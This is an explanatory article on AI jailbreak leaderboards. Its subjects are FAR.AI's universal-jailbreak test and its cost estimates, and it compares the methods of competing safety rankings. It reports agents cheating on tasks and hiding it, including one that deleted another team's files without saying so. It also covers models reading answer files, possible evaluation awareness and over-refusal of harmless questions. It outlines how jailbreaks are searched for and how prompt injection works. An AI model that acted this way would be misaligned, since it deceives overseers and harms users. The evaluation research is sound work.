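Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it gets real help with at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The word is a little misleading, because a jailbreak that works only for cyberattacks still counts. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, explained in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the domains are meant to match different attackers, since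 the people who write ransomware are mostly not the people who build bombs.

Gleave also thinks testers may pay too much attention to universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak that gets a model to reveal a single key step in making a weapon could do great harm, but FAR.AI would not count it.

### The requests and the attacks

FAR.AI put together 360 harmful requests, 72 for each domain. Half ask for dangerous technical information without giving a purpose, and the other half make the harmful purpose obvious. The 75% bar applies to both halves combined, so a jailbreak that worked on every technical request would still have to work on half of the openly malicious ones.

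A jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted the technical requests, and two outside experts reviewed each one. The experts largely agreed that the biology, cyber, and radiological and nuclear requests were realistic and clearly harmful. They agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where a procedure may also have uses in industry or teaching. A model that answers an ambiguous request isn't necessarily failing, so the test could exaggerate weaknesses in those two domains.

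Two other checks suggest that any such effect is small. FAR.AI asked the four models to classify every request, and in all but one of 1,440 cases they labelled it harmful or blocked it. FAR.AI also sent each request ten times without a jailbreak. Fable 5 gave real help with none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini with one each, and Grok with 15. The models already treat nearly all of these requests as off limits, and the test measures whether they still do under attack.

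FAR.AI assembled its attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. The blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, which FAR.AI calls candidates or variants, and it tested 1,500 of them. Software picked 1,000 at random. One experienced red-teamer put together the other 500 from blocks that tend to work in practice, without tailoring them to any particular model or domain.

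### Three stages of elimination

FAR.AI tested the candidates in three stages and dropped the weak ones early, because trying every candidate on every request against all four models would have taken more than two million attempts. It judged each candidate separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 to continue |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 to continue |
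| 3 | All 72 | 54 to count as universal |

The first stage loses few good candidates. A candidate that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight. One that works on only half has a 64% chance of passing this stage, but almost no chance of reaching 54 out of 72. The final 72 include the 32 requests from the earlier stages, which may raise the surviving candidates' scores slightly.

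### How FAR.AI graded the answers

Judging whether an answer gives real help is harder than spotting a refusal. Developers now train some models to give safe partial answers to dangerous questions. Gleave gives the example of a model that answers a question about building explosives with a list of licensed pyrotechnicians. A tester who counted every helpful-sounding opening as a jailbreak would report far too many.

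FAR.AI used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to give each answer three scores between 0 and 1. The first two measure how fully the answer complies with the request and how well it addresses the attacker's actual goal, and both must reach 0.75 for the answer to count. The third is the share of expected harmful details that the answer contains, and it must reach 0.5. FAR.AI drew up the lists of expected details from the jailbroken DeepSeek model's answers, so an equally dangerous answer that took a different approach could score too low to count.

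Five members of FAR.AI's red team checked the grader by labelling 600 answers by hand. The grader agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of them. It wrongly counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful answers as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

These figures include a second review of the 84 answers on which the grader and the labellers had disagreed. The reviewers did not know either verdict, and they agreed with the grader in 18 cases. FAR.AI did not review the answers on which both had agreed, so this step could only raise the agreement rate, which was 86.0% before the review.

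The grader's mistakes mostly make models look safer than they are, and these mistakes have a large effect near the 75% bar. If the grader missed 23.6% of every jailbreak's successes, one that worked on all 72 requests in a domain would score about 76% and barely qualify. In biology, where the grader missed 33%, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 67% and usually fail to qualify.

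The misses are probably not spread so evenly, because a complete answer is easier to recognize than a borderline one. FAR.AI did find ten universal biological jailbreaks against an older model, Grok 4.3, so the bar can be met. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks is weaker evidence of security in biology than in cyber, where the grader missed only 11% of real jailbreaks.

The check also can't show how often the grader misses jailbreaks of the strongest models. The 600 answers came from Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, of which only Gemini was in the ranking. According to the final labels, none of the 200 answers from Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 was a real jailbreak, so the grader had none to miss. Timm and colleagues argue that grading errors do not affect the comparison between models, but their evidence is only that the miss rates for Gemini and Grok 4.3 were similar. The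 200 failed attempts do suggest that attacks of this kind rarely work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

### What the test found

The table shows the main results. A jailbreak that is universal in several domains counts once.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
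| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

Grok did worse than Gemini by more than chance would explain. Allowing for sampling error, Grok's result from random search could have been between about 50 and 80, and Gemini's between about 11 and 28.

The expert red-teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Against Gemini, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. They did best against the same models and in the same domains as the random ones, so Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert made better use of known weak points but did not find new kinds.

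Grok and Gemini had poor results except in biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak against either model. When FAR.AI sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Google's systems blocked at least 97% of them before Gemini produced any answer, and SpaceXAI's blocked more than 80% for Grok. Neither company's systems blocked more than 9% of requests in cyber, explosives, or radiological and nuclear threats.

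Gleave offers two explanations. Developers worked on biology first, and he thinks safeguards take about a year of refinement before they are reliable. Dangerous questions are also easier to separate from harmless ones in biology than in chemistry. International conventions already list the main chemical weapons, so the sensitive knowledge is mostly about manufacturing, which has many ordinary uses. But Gleave does not accept this as an excuse for models that also help people who openly say they want to cause harm, and he thinks the developers haven't tried hard enough.

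More capable models do not seem to automatically have better safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk based on two years of testing with most of the frontier developers, Davies reported only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

SpaceXAI also apparently improved Grok's safeguards against biological jailbreaks without improving them in the other four domains. FAR.AI had tested Grok 4.3 about two weeks earlier. The expert's candidates included ten universal biological jailbreaks against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other domains, the expert had about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more against Grok 4.5 overall. FAR.AI also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no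 universal jailbreaks against either.

### Two ways to calculate the cost

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what it spent on random search against a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so it spent about $3,650 on Grok and about $5,000 on Gemini.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, overstates the result of the $58 attack on Grok by describing it as one that worked in every domain. A jailbreak had to be universal in only one domain to count. Most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in just one domain, and none was universal in biology.

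An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate how much someone would spend before finding the first. They imagine an attacker who works through the candidates in random order. The attacker tries each on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Any candidate that passes gets a longer test of 103 requests in total, and the attacker stops at the first one that reaches 75%. A test of 103 requests is just large enough to distinguish reliably between a success rate of 75% and one of 85%. The expected cost has four parts:

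cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

Suppose each attempt costs $0.01 and 5% of candidates pass the first test. Every candidate takes 8 attempts, and the 5% that pass take another 95, so the average is 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. If five out of 1,000 candidates are reliable universal jailbreaks, the attacker can expect to test about 200 candidates to find one. The cost so far is $0.01 × 12.75 × 200 = $25.50.

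The last factor in the formula is a correction for how much the successful jailbreaks resemble each other. For each pair, FAR.AI divides the number of building blocks the two share by the total number of distinct building blocks they use, leaving out any that every candidate contains. If the result is 0.25 for every pair among the five jailbreaks, the correction is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2. It can range from 1, when all five are completely different, to 5, when they are identical. With a correction of 2, the final estimate is $0.01 × 12.75 × 200 × 2 = $51.

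Timm and colleagues explain the correction by comparing two models that each have ten known jailbreaks. If the ten against one model are variations on a single idea, they reveal one weakness, while ten unrelated jailbreaks reveal ten. This is a sensible way to compare safeguards, because a developer might block all ten variations with one fix. But the imagined attacker picks candidates at random and will find a working one just as quickly whether or not the working ones resemble each other, so the correction makes the estimate higher than what the attacker would probably spend.

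The table shows the resulting estimates for the two weaker models.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

The launch post gives only $24 for Grok in cyber because it uses the simple average. FAR.AI divided its spending on cyber attacks against Grok by the number of universal cyber jailbreaks it found, counting each in full. The $206 estimate includes the longer test and the correction for near-duplicates. It also gives less weight to jailbreaks that barely reach 75%, because they could easily fail when the attacker retests them. Under the paper's formula, a jailbreak with a measured success rate of exactly 75% counts as roughly a third of one.

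Grok's weakest domain also depends on which measure is used. Cyber is its cheapest domain by the simple average, but by the other measure it is the most expensive of the four where FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks. This may be because many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks closely resemble each other or barely meet the threshold, but Timm and colleagues don't publish the separate parts of the calculation for each domain, so readers can't check. A developer using these figures to decide what to fix first would reach opposite conclusions about cyber depending on the measure.

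The order of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied the length of the first test, the 75% bar and other settings, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini. If the attacker skips the first test and runs all 103 requests on every candidate, breaking Grok costs $719 to $954 and breaking Gemini costs $1,900 to $6,200, both higher than before and again excluding biology.

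### Why the top two models have the same figure

When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreaks, the formula would give an infinite cost, so Timm and colleagues use a statistical rule to set a lower limit. If 1,000 random candidates all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all possible candidates work. They put three into the formula instead of zero and report the result as a minimum.

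This minimum depends heavily on how long FAR.AI searched. If it had tried 10,000 random candidates without success, the figure would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguards. The figure is also an estimate of what an attacker searching at random would spend on average. A lucky attacker could pay much less, and the estimate doesn't cover skilled attackers.

All the results without a universal jailbreak have the same minimum of $14,200. These results cover every domain for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and biology for Grok and Gemini. The figure shows that the same kind of search failed each time, but not whether Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better protected in biology than Grok.

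The minimum is $14,200 for all four models, although the formula should produce different minimums because an attempt costs more on some models than on others. The minimum also stays the same when the attacker skips the first test, although this should multiply the attempts per candidate by as much as 13. Timm and colleagues seem to have applied one common ceiling, but their appendix doesn't explain how they calculated it.

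Fable 5 could also have many undiscovered jailbreaks even though 1,000 random tries found none. If 300,000 of the 100 million combinations (0.3%) worked against it, a random search of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding none. Such a large number is less likely because the expert's 500 candidates also failed against Fable 5, after doing so well against Grok and Gemini.

### What the test leaves out

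FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, which it wrote in advance and did not change in response to a model's answers. A determined attacker would study each refusal and adapt, but FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because they would have cost too much to run across so many candidates and requests. Adaptive attacks can work where fixed ones fail, and UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI can still break the best-protected models, though it takes weeks.

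FAR.AI also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. Its labellers were not specialists in the five domains, and they looked for answers detailed enough for a specialist to assess. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Gleave cites an ETH Zurich study in which jailbroken models lost up to 92% of their accuracy on maths questions, and newer Anthropic work that found almost no loss in recent frontier models. If some of Grok's answers were wrong, FAR.AI's count would overstate how much the jailbreaks help an attacker. Such errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 385 universal jailbreaks and none.

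All the expert results depend on one red-teamer, and another might have found more or fewer jailbreaks. FAR.AI learned what works partly from its other testing jobs, some of them for developers in the ranking, so those ties could have affected the expert results in either direction.

The models did not all run under the same settings, but the differences don't undermine the ranking. FAR.AI ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini at their highest reasoning level throughout, but started Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this put the two top-ranked models at a disadvantage. FAR.AI also limited Gemini's answers to 8,192 tokens, compared with 30,000 for Grok and 128,000 for the other two. It found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of cases under the lower limit, and a cut-off could only have hidden some of Gemini's failures.

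The choice of grader is a more serious problem, because one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, graded answers from another, GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol treats a dangerous detail as safe to reveal, GPT-5.4-mini might make the same mistake and overlook it. In the first round of labelling, humans marked five GPT-5.5 answers as jailbreaks, none of which the grader had flagged. After the second look, FAR.AI decided that none of the five was a real jailbreak. The sample therefore shows no sign of bias, but it can't rule bias out because it contained no confirmed jailbreaks. If FAR.AI kept the answers, it could have another company's model grade them again at little cost.

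The dollar figures cover only what an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software pays for the model's answers. They exclude the attacker's working time and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Gleave thinks bans are currently weak because resellers make it easy to get a new account. He suggests that developers require a deposit, perhaps $500, before giving a customer access to their latest model. Losing a $500 deposit would cost an attacker more than eight times the $58 for finding a jailbreak against Grok.

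The ranking doesn't count how often safeguards block harmless work, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect result. Gleave says Fable 5 flagged his question about how sake is fermented as a biology risk and passed it to a weaker model. Some of the strength of Fable 5's safeguards may come from blocking this broadly. Developers can do that more easily in biology than in cyber, where many paying customers ask for things that look like an attack.

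FAR.AI also left open models out of the first version while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave says a later version will include them, and that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a frontier open model. Struppek and colleagues had already reported that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards failed almost every time. So although Grok 4.5 ranks last of the four models, it is probably not the easiest capable model for an attacker to break.

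### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published the ranking together with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which covers the same five domains as the test. The standard calls for reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards that prevent any known or easily discovered version of the listed attacks from reliably getting dangerous help. The test of this standard found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the standard.

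The standard sets a minimum, so failing it is more informative than passing. One confirmed universal jailbreak shows that a model has a weakness that other companies' defences can block. A pass shows only that the model withstood the fixed attacks FAR.AI sampled, and Timm and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee security.

The standard sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable" or "readily discoverable", and no minimum number of candidates a tester must try before declaring a pass. Timm and colleagues treat any universal jailbreak in these domains as a reason to improve the safeguards. By that rule, a developer could pass after 1,500 attempts and fail after 15,000. Testers would need to agree on a fixed number of attempts before using the standard to certify models.

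The paper recommends filters on inputs and outputs, monitors on the model's reasoning and activations, and training that stops users from overriding the developer's instructions. It also advises developers to test combinations of attacks. If Gleave could have only one safeguard, he would choose a monitor that reads both the model's reasoning and its answer. He has found that even a jailbroken model usually writes out the harmful plan in its reasoning, where the monitor can detect it.

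According to Timm and colleagues, developers can meet the standard by adopting published defences that their competitors already use. But the researchers also say that the strongest safeguards they tested seem to have taken more than a year of repeated work. SpaceXAI and Google can copy the general methods but will still have to build and tune the filters for their own models.

FAR.AI promised to test new models as they came out and to revise the standard as attacks and defences changed. Newer models had come out by November 2026, but FAR.AI does not appear to have added any results. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which uses different tests, already covers GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's figures describe the four models as they were in late June and July, and the developers may have changed their filters since.

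## Why safety rankings disagree and how they can mislead

Grok 4.5 came last of the four models in FAR.AI's ranking. A later version, Grok 4.7, did badly in one of Gray Swan's tests but ranks third on the *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* from the security company F5. All three results could be right, because the testers measured different things on different versions of the model.

### Four rankings and who is behind them

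Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on December 1, 2026, gives a separate score for each of its 17 benchmarks. Two measure how often jailbreaks get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, while others measure how agents behave when nobody is attacking them. Gray Swan collects attacks through public contests, which have paid more than $1 million in prizes, and keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

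Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a Safety Index the same day. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a single score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones on the same subjects. Four of the index's five evaluations are public. Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether refusals hold up against common jailbreaking techniques.

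Cisco and F5 both sell security products. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who work at Cisco, say its leaderboard gives equal weight to single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation. They promise detailed results for each type of attack but don't say whether Cisco will publish the prompts. F5's main score, CASI, measures resistance to common jailbreaks and similar attacks, and a second, ARS, covers longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

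| Ranking | What it counts | Models | Funding, partners and business interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Successful attacks, cheating and other behaviour, scored separately | 78 in all, 54 in the chemical and biological tests, 20 in the cheating test | Pays for the tracker itself, sells private tests to developers, works with Nvidia |
| Artificial Analysis | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones | 56 | Nvidia, Microsoft and 24 other organizations helped with its list of risks |
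| Cisco | Resistance to short and long attacks | Number not given at launch | Sells AI security products |
| F5 | Resistance to common attacks, and safety as an agent | Publishes a top ten | Runs the tests with its own red-teaming product |

All of these publishers have commercial interests. Gray Swan says it keeps editorial control of its results, but Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings they can cite in their model cards, and the company's chief scientist joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The tracker's changelog also lists results for a version of an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan seems to be scoring at least one model that carries its own name. Models may well need extra protection, but Cisco and F5 can win business if their tables persuade companies of this.

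The publishers also overlap. Gray Swan and Cisco both supported the risk list behind the Artificial Analysis index. Nvidia helped write that list and is working with Gray Swan on 12 more benchmarks. If the rankings prioritize the same harms, this is partly because the same organizations discussed them together. There is no sign that the partnership protected Nvidia's scores, since an Nvidia model came last in Gray Swan's latest contest.

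### Where the developers stand

The table compares Gray Swan's cheating test with F5's top ten, ordered by what appears to be the CASI score.

| Developer | Share of runs with cheating (Gray Swan) | Place in F5's top ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% | GPT-5.4 fourth, GPT-6 Luna tenth |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 4.1% each, Opus 5 14.1% | Claude Sonnet 5 first, Opus 5 fifth, Opus 5.5 eighth, and three others |
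| Google | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% | None |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 50.9% | Grok 4.7 High third |

Grok's two results don't conflict, because the tests measure different kinds of safety. F5 counts successful attacks, while Gray Swan counts how often an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in an ordinary task with no attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it. A model could do this and still be very good at refusing jailbreaks.

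The table also shows why a developer's name is a poor guide to its models. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% in the cheating test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats much less than Opus 5, but F5 ranks the older model slightly higher. F5 also labels some entries with a setting, such as "High" for Grok 4.7 and "Max Effort" for Claude Fable 5.1, and the same model might score differently at another setting. These results can't show whether SpaceXAI improved its safeguards between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, because that would require testing both versions with the same attacks.

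Small gaps between scores may be due to chance. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right. On another set of similar questions, it could plausibly score between 74% and 89%, so a rival with 87 may not be better. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5 in Gray Swan's cheating test. Its lead over Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, could be partly luck, but its lead over Grok 4.7 could not. In F5's table, only about 1.5 points separate third place from ninth.

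Safety rankings have sources of error besides sampling. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, publishes another safety ranking, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. It warns that its automated graders make mistakes and that a model can respond differently to the same prompt.

### Different attacks on different systems

Rankings of jailbreak resistance can disagree because each uses its own attacks. MLCommons says many organizations test with informal collections of attacks, which makes their results hard to reproduce. It has proposed a common classification of single-message jailbreaks based on how each one works. Testers could then show which kinds of attack they had covered, even if they used different prompts.

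Two results with the same benchmark's name may not be comparable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* contains 400 harmful requests, which the original evaluation combines with 16 attack methods. Another Stanford group's safety leaderboard sends the requests directly, with no jailbreak, and uses a different grader. A model could refuse nearly all of the direct requests and still comply under several of the attacks.

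The number of attempts matters too. In one of Gray Swan's tests, an attacker plants harmful instructions in material that an agent reads while working for someone else. This is called indirect prompt injection. Gemini 4 Argon had a 2.3% chance of falling for at least one of 15 different attacks, the best result, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a 94.3% chance, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Faisal describes the second figure as success in 94.3% of attempts, which would make the model look far weaker than it is. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be:

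1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵

By this formula, a 94.3% chance over 15 attempts corresponds to only about 17% for each one.

Gray Swan reports its chemical and biological results for a single attempt. On chemical weapons, jailbreaks had a 1.4% chance of working against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If an attacker made 15 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would work would rise to about 19% and 59%. The true figures are probably lower, because a request that a model refuses once is more likely to fail again. But attackers try more than once, and InternetUA reports that Gray Swan found these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

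An average score can hide a model's weakness. Suppose a model resists 95% of single-message attacks but only 45% of those spread over a longer conversation. Cisco would average these into a score of 70%, which it labels "Good", even though an attacker could choose the longer conversation. Cisco also shows the two results separately in each model's entry, and anyone choosing a chatbot should look at the lower one.

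The rankings also differ in whether they measure a bare model or the whole product around it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where any filters apply, but runs open models itself without safety filters. It wants to copy what a motivated attacker could do, since someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. A company that runs the same open model behind good filters might be better protected than the index suggests.

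Cisco tests every model without added safeguards, although Sambamoorthy and colleagues warn that some cloud services have filters that customers can't switch off. Testing this way compares the models' own training fairly, but it can badly underrate a hosted product. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on its blocking systems to stop a jailbreak that its refusal training missed. Accurate rankings of bare models and of products could therefore put it at opposite ends.

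### Training to the test

A developer that has seen a benchmark's harmful requests can train its model to refuse those requests without making it much safer against new ones. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios in July 2026 that if every model scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. Such scores could also mean that all the models have become safer.

The evidence that public answers inflate scores is firmer for tests of hacking ability. US CAISI searched its records for Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and found four cases in which an OpenAI model had used a solution it found online. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a much bigger problem after giving 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and auditing all 1,518 runs. Under ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1%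 without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read files in the test system that contained the answer.

The strictest instructions not to cheat cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after being given one of the warnings. These models found the answers during the test, which is different from training on them beforehand. Keeping the questions and answers private makes both much harder.

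Artificial Analysis has been making its other rankings rely more on private tests. In November, it announced that private datasets now make up 45% of its index of models that make decisions, up from 25% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In its main index of AI ability, the share of evaluations with private questions or answers reached 60% in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The Safety Index relies much more on public tests, so developers have more chance to prepare for it.

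New private questions can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that his team was asked for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, built on unpublished software flaws. The team would have had to buy information about those flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

A ranker that keeps its test questions from the public still reveals them to the developer when it tests a hosted model, because it has to send them to the developer's servers. Safety monitors there may flag and store the questions. The ranker can ask the developer not to keep the questions or train on them, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer complied.

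### Trial runs and later changes

A developer can also improve its result by testing several versions of a model in private and publishing only the best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Chatbot Arena measured which answers people preferred, not safety, but the same method would work on a safety ranking.

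Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model, and attacks succeed against each of them 5% of the time. It tests each version with 200 attacks. By chance, some versions will do better than others, and the best will on average show an attack success rate of just under 3%. If the developer releases that version and reports its score, readers will think the safeguards are much stronger than they are.

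Rankers can prevent this by counting only a model's first result, or by publishing how many private tests came before it. Developers would lose some secrecy about unreleased models, and some might then ask for fewer early tests, which would be bad for safety. Gray Swan is in a delicate position because it sells private tests and also runs a public tracker. It says it publishes every result on the tracker, but in its November contest it tested 26 models and ranked 24. There may be a simple reason, such as too few attempts on the other two, but an explanation would help.

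F5's trend chart has a milder version of the same problem. It shows each developer's highest-scoring model in each month's top ten, so a developer with many models has more chances to do well.

A result can also go out of date when a developer changes a filter without changing the model's name. OpenAI reported its improvements to GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, but a developer could also loosen a filter that annoyed its customers. A ranking that never repeated its test would not show the change.

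Gray Swan dates its measurements and keeps a public log of changes to the tracker. Artificial Analysis leaves its launch results unchanged and updates a separate leaderboard. Readers can see from the date how old a score is, but only a repeat test can show whether it still holds. Repeat tests work best if the ranker runs them unannounced from ordinary accounts, so the public learns the schedule only afterwards. Each repeat also sends the private questions to the developer again.

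### When refusing too much looks like safety

Unlike FAR.AI, Artificial Analysis also tests harmless requests, so that a model can't come first just by refusing everything. In its score, it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones, because the harms covered are so serious.

A combined score can still make very different models look alike. Suppose refusing harmful requests counted for 70% of the score and answering harmless ones for 30%. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests but answered only 70% of harmless ones would score about 90. Another that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score about 92. A hospital might prefer the second model and a toy company the first, but they would need to see both parts of the score to choose.

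Rankings also depend on which requests they test. Artificial Analysis began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. This makes its results easier to defend, but caution causes the most trouble when the same request could come from an attacker or a professional, as in penetration testing. A good score on clear-cut requests doesn't show how a model handles these ambiguous ones.

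Public tests of excessive caution also become less useful over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* has 450 prompts, which pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with questions that are dangerous. The lab has results for 81 models and marks the test as saturated, meaning scores are so high that the test no longer separates the models well. New harmless questions would be safer to publish than new questions about weapons, but developers could train on them just as easily, so a ranker would have to keep some private.

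### Models that notice tests

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models are learning to recognize when someone is evaluating them. When Apollo Research evaluated GPT-5.5, the model often seemed to suspect a test. That doesn't prove it would behave differently otherwise, but if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how safe it is in normal use.

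This is a bigger problem for tests of an agent's own conduct than for tests of filters, because a filter blocks the same text whether or not the main model suspects a test, while an agent that recognizes a cheating test could do the job properly there and take shortcuts elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% may be a fair measure of how it behaves in real use, but readers can't tell from the rate alone.

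Testers can check a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but outsiders who use the public product usually can't read all of that reasoning. Testers can also make tests harder to tell apart from ordinary work, which requires keeping the scenarios secret because a published one could end up in the next model's training data. But realistic tests can be dangerous, as UK AISI found when agents in a realistic hacking test acted against real people. A ranker can reduce this risk by making a simulated office or website more convincing instead of connecting the test to the internet.

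### Private questions or reproducible results

Keeping the questions secret protects a ranking against most of these tricks, but it also shields the ranker from criticism, because outsiders may never find out if the questions are badly chosen or the grader makes mistakes. Gray Swan lets anyone reuse its charts and data, so readers can check its averages, but they can't check whether a particular biology question was dangerous or whether the model's answer should have counted as a failure.

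The Stanford lab, by contrast, releases each model's result on every HarmBench question. Outsiders can look for faulty questions, try another grader or rerun the whole test. But developers can study the questions too, and the lab marks HarmBench as saturated.

ISED recommends that rankers publish some of their questions, keep the rest private, and compare each model's results on the two sets. If a model refuses 98% of the public harmful requests but only 80% of equally difficult private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the public set. The comparison works only if the two sets are equally difficult, and outsiders have to trust the ranker on that.

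Evaluators disagree about how many test questions to keep private. ISED thinks they must withhold a large share, because a developer can use even a few published questions to generate many similar ones for training. For tests about weapons or hacking, ISED suggests that evaluators publish how they built and checked the test, perhaps with invented examples, and show the sensitive parts only to vetted people with a legitimate need. It considers government institutes well suited to keeping the private questions.

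A ranker could also retire some of its less dangerous questions each year and publish them with the old answers and grades. Critics could then check past results in full without helping developers prepare for the next round. But they would get the evidence late, and the ranker would have to keep paying for new questions.

### Questions to ask of any safety ranking

- **What does the number count?** It may describe single attempts, the chance of at least one success in many attempts, or behaviour with no attacker at all.
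- **Which version did the ranker test, with what settings, and when?** A score for last year's model, or for a smaller model from the same company, is weak evidence about the one on sale today.
- **Did the test include the developer's filters?** A company that plans to run an open model on its own computers needs a different answer from someone using a hosted chatbot.
- **How hard did the attackers try?** Surviving a list of common jailbreaks says little about a skilled person who adapts to each refusal.
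- **How often does the model refuse harmless requests?** If the ranking doesn't say, a high place may partly reflect excessive caution.
- **Is the gap between two models larger than the margin of error?** If not, treat them as tied.
- **Who has seen the questions, and were there private trial runs?** The developer may have seen them during an earlier test even if the public never has.
- **What does the publisher sell, and to whom?** Look for customers and partners among the companies it ranks.
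- **Can anyone else check the grading?** If only the ranker has seen the answers, a second team's results on the same model are worth more than another decimal place.

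## How a public ranking could change what developers do

FAR.AI wants its ranking to improve safeguards as well as compare them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, it says it hopes to turn security into "a race worth winning". This can happen only if a bad result harms something the developer cares about, such as sales or reputation, and if fixing the safeguards is more attractive to the developer than disputing or ignoring the result.

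### From a score to a decision

Customers are the most obvious source of pressure on developers, and Artificial Analysis says its Safety Index is meant to help users and decision-makers choose a model. A customer is likely to act on a score if another model does the same job at a similar price and if weak safeguards would hurt the customer. Weak safeguards against the dangers FAR.AI tests often don't hurt the customer. For example, a company that uses Grok to write software loses nothing if a stranger uses Grok to plan a chemical attack.

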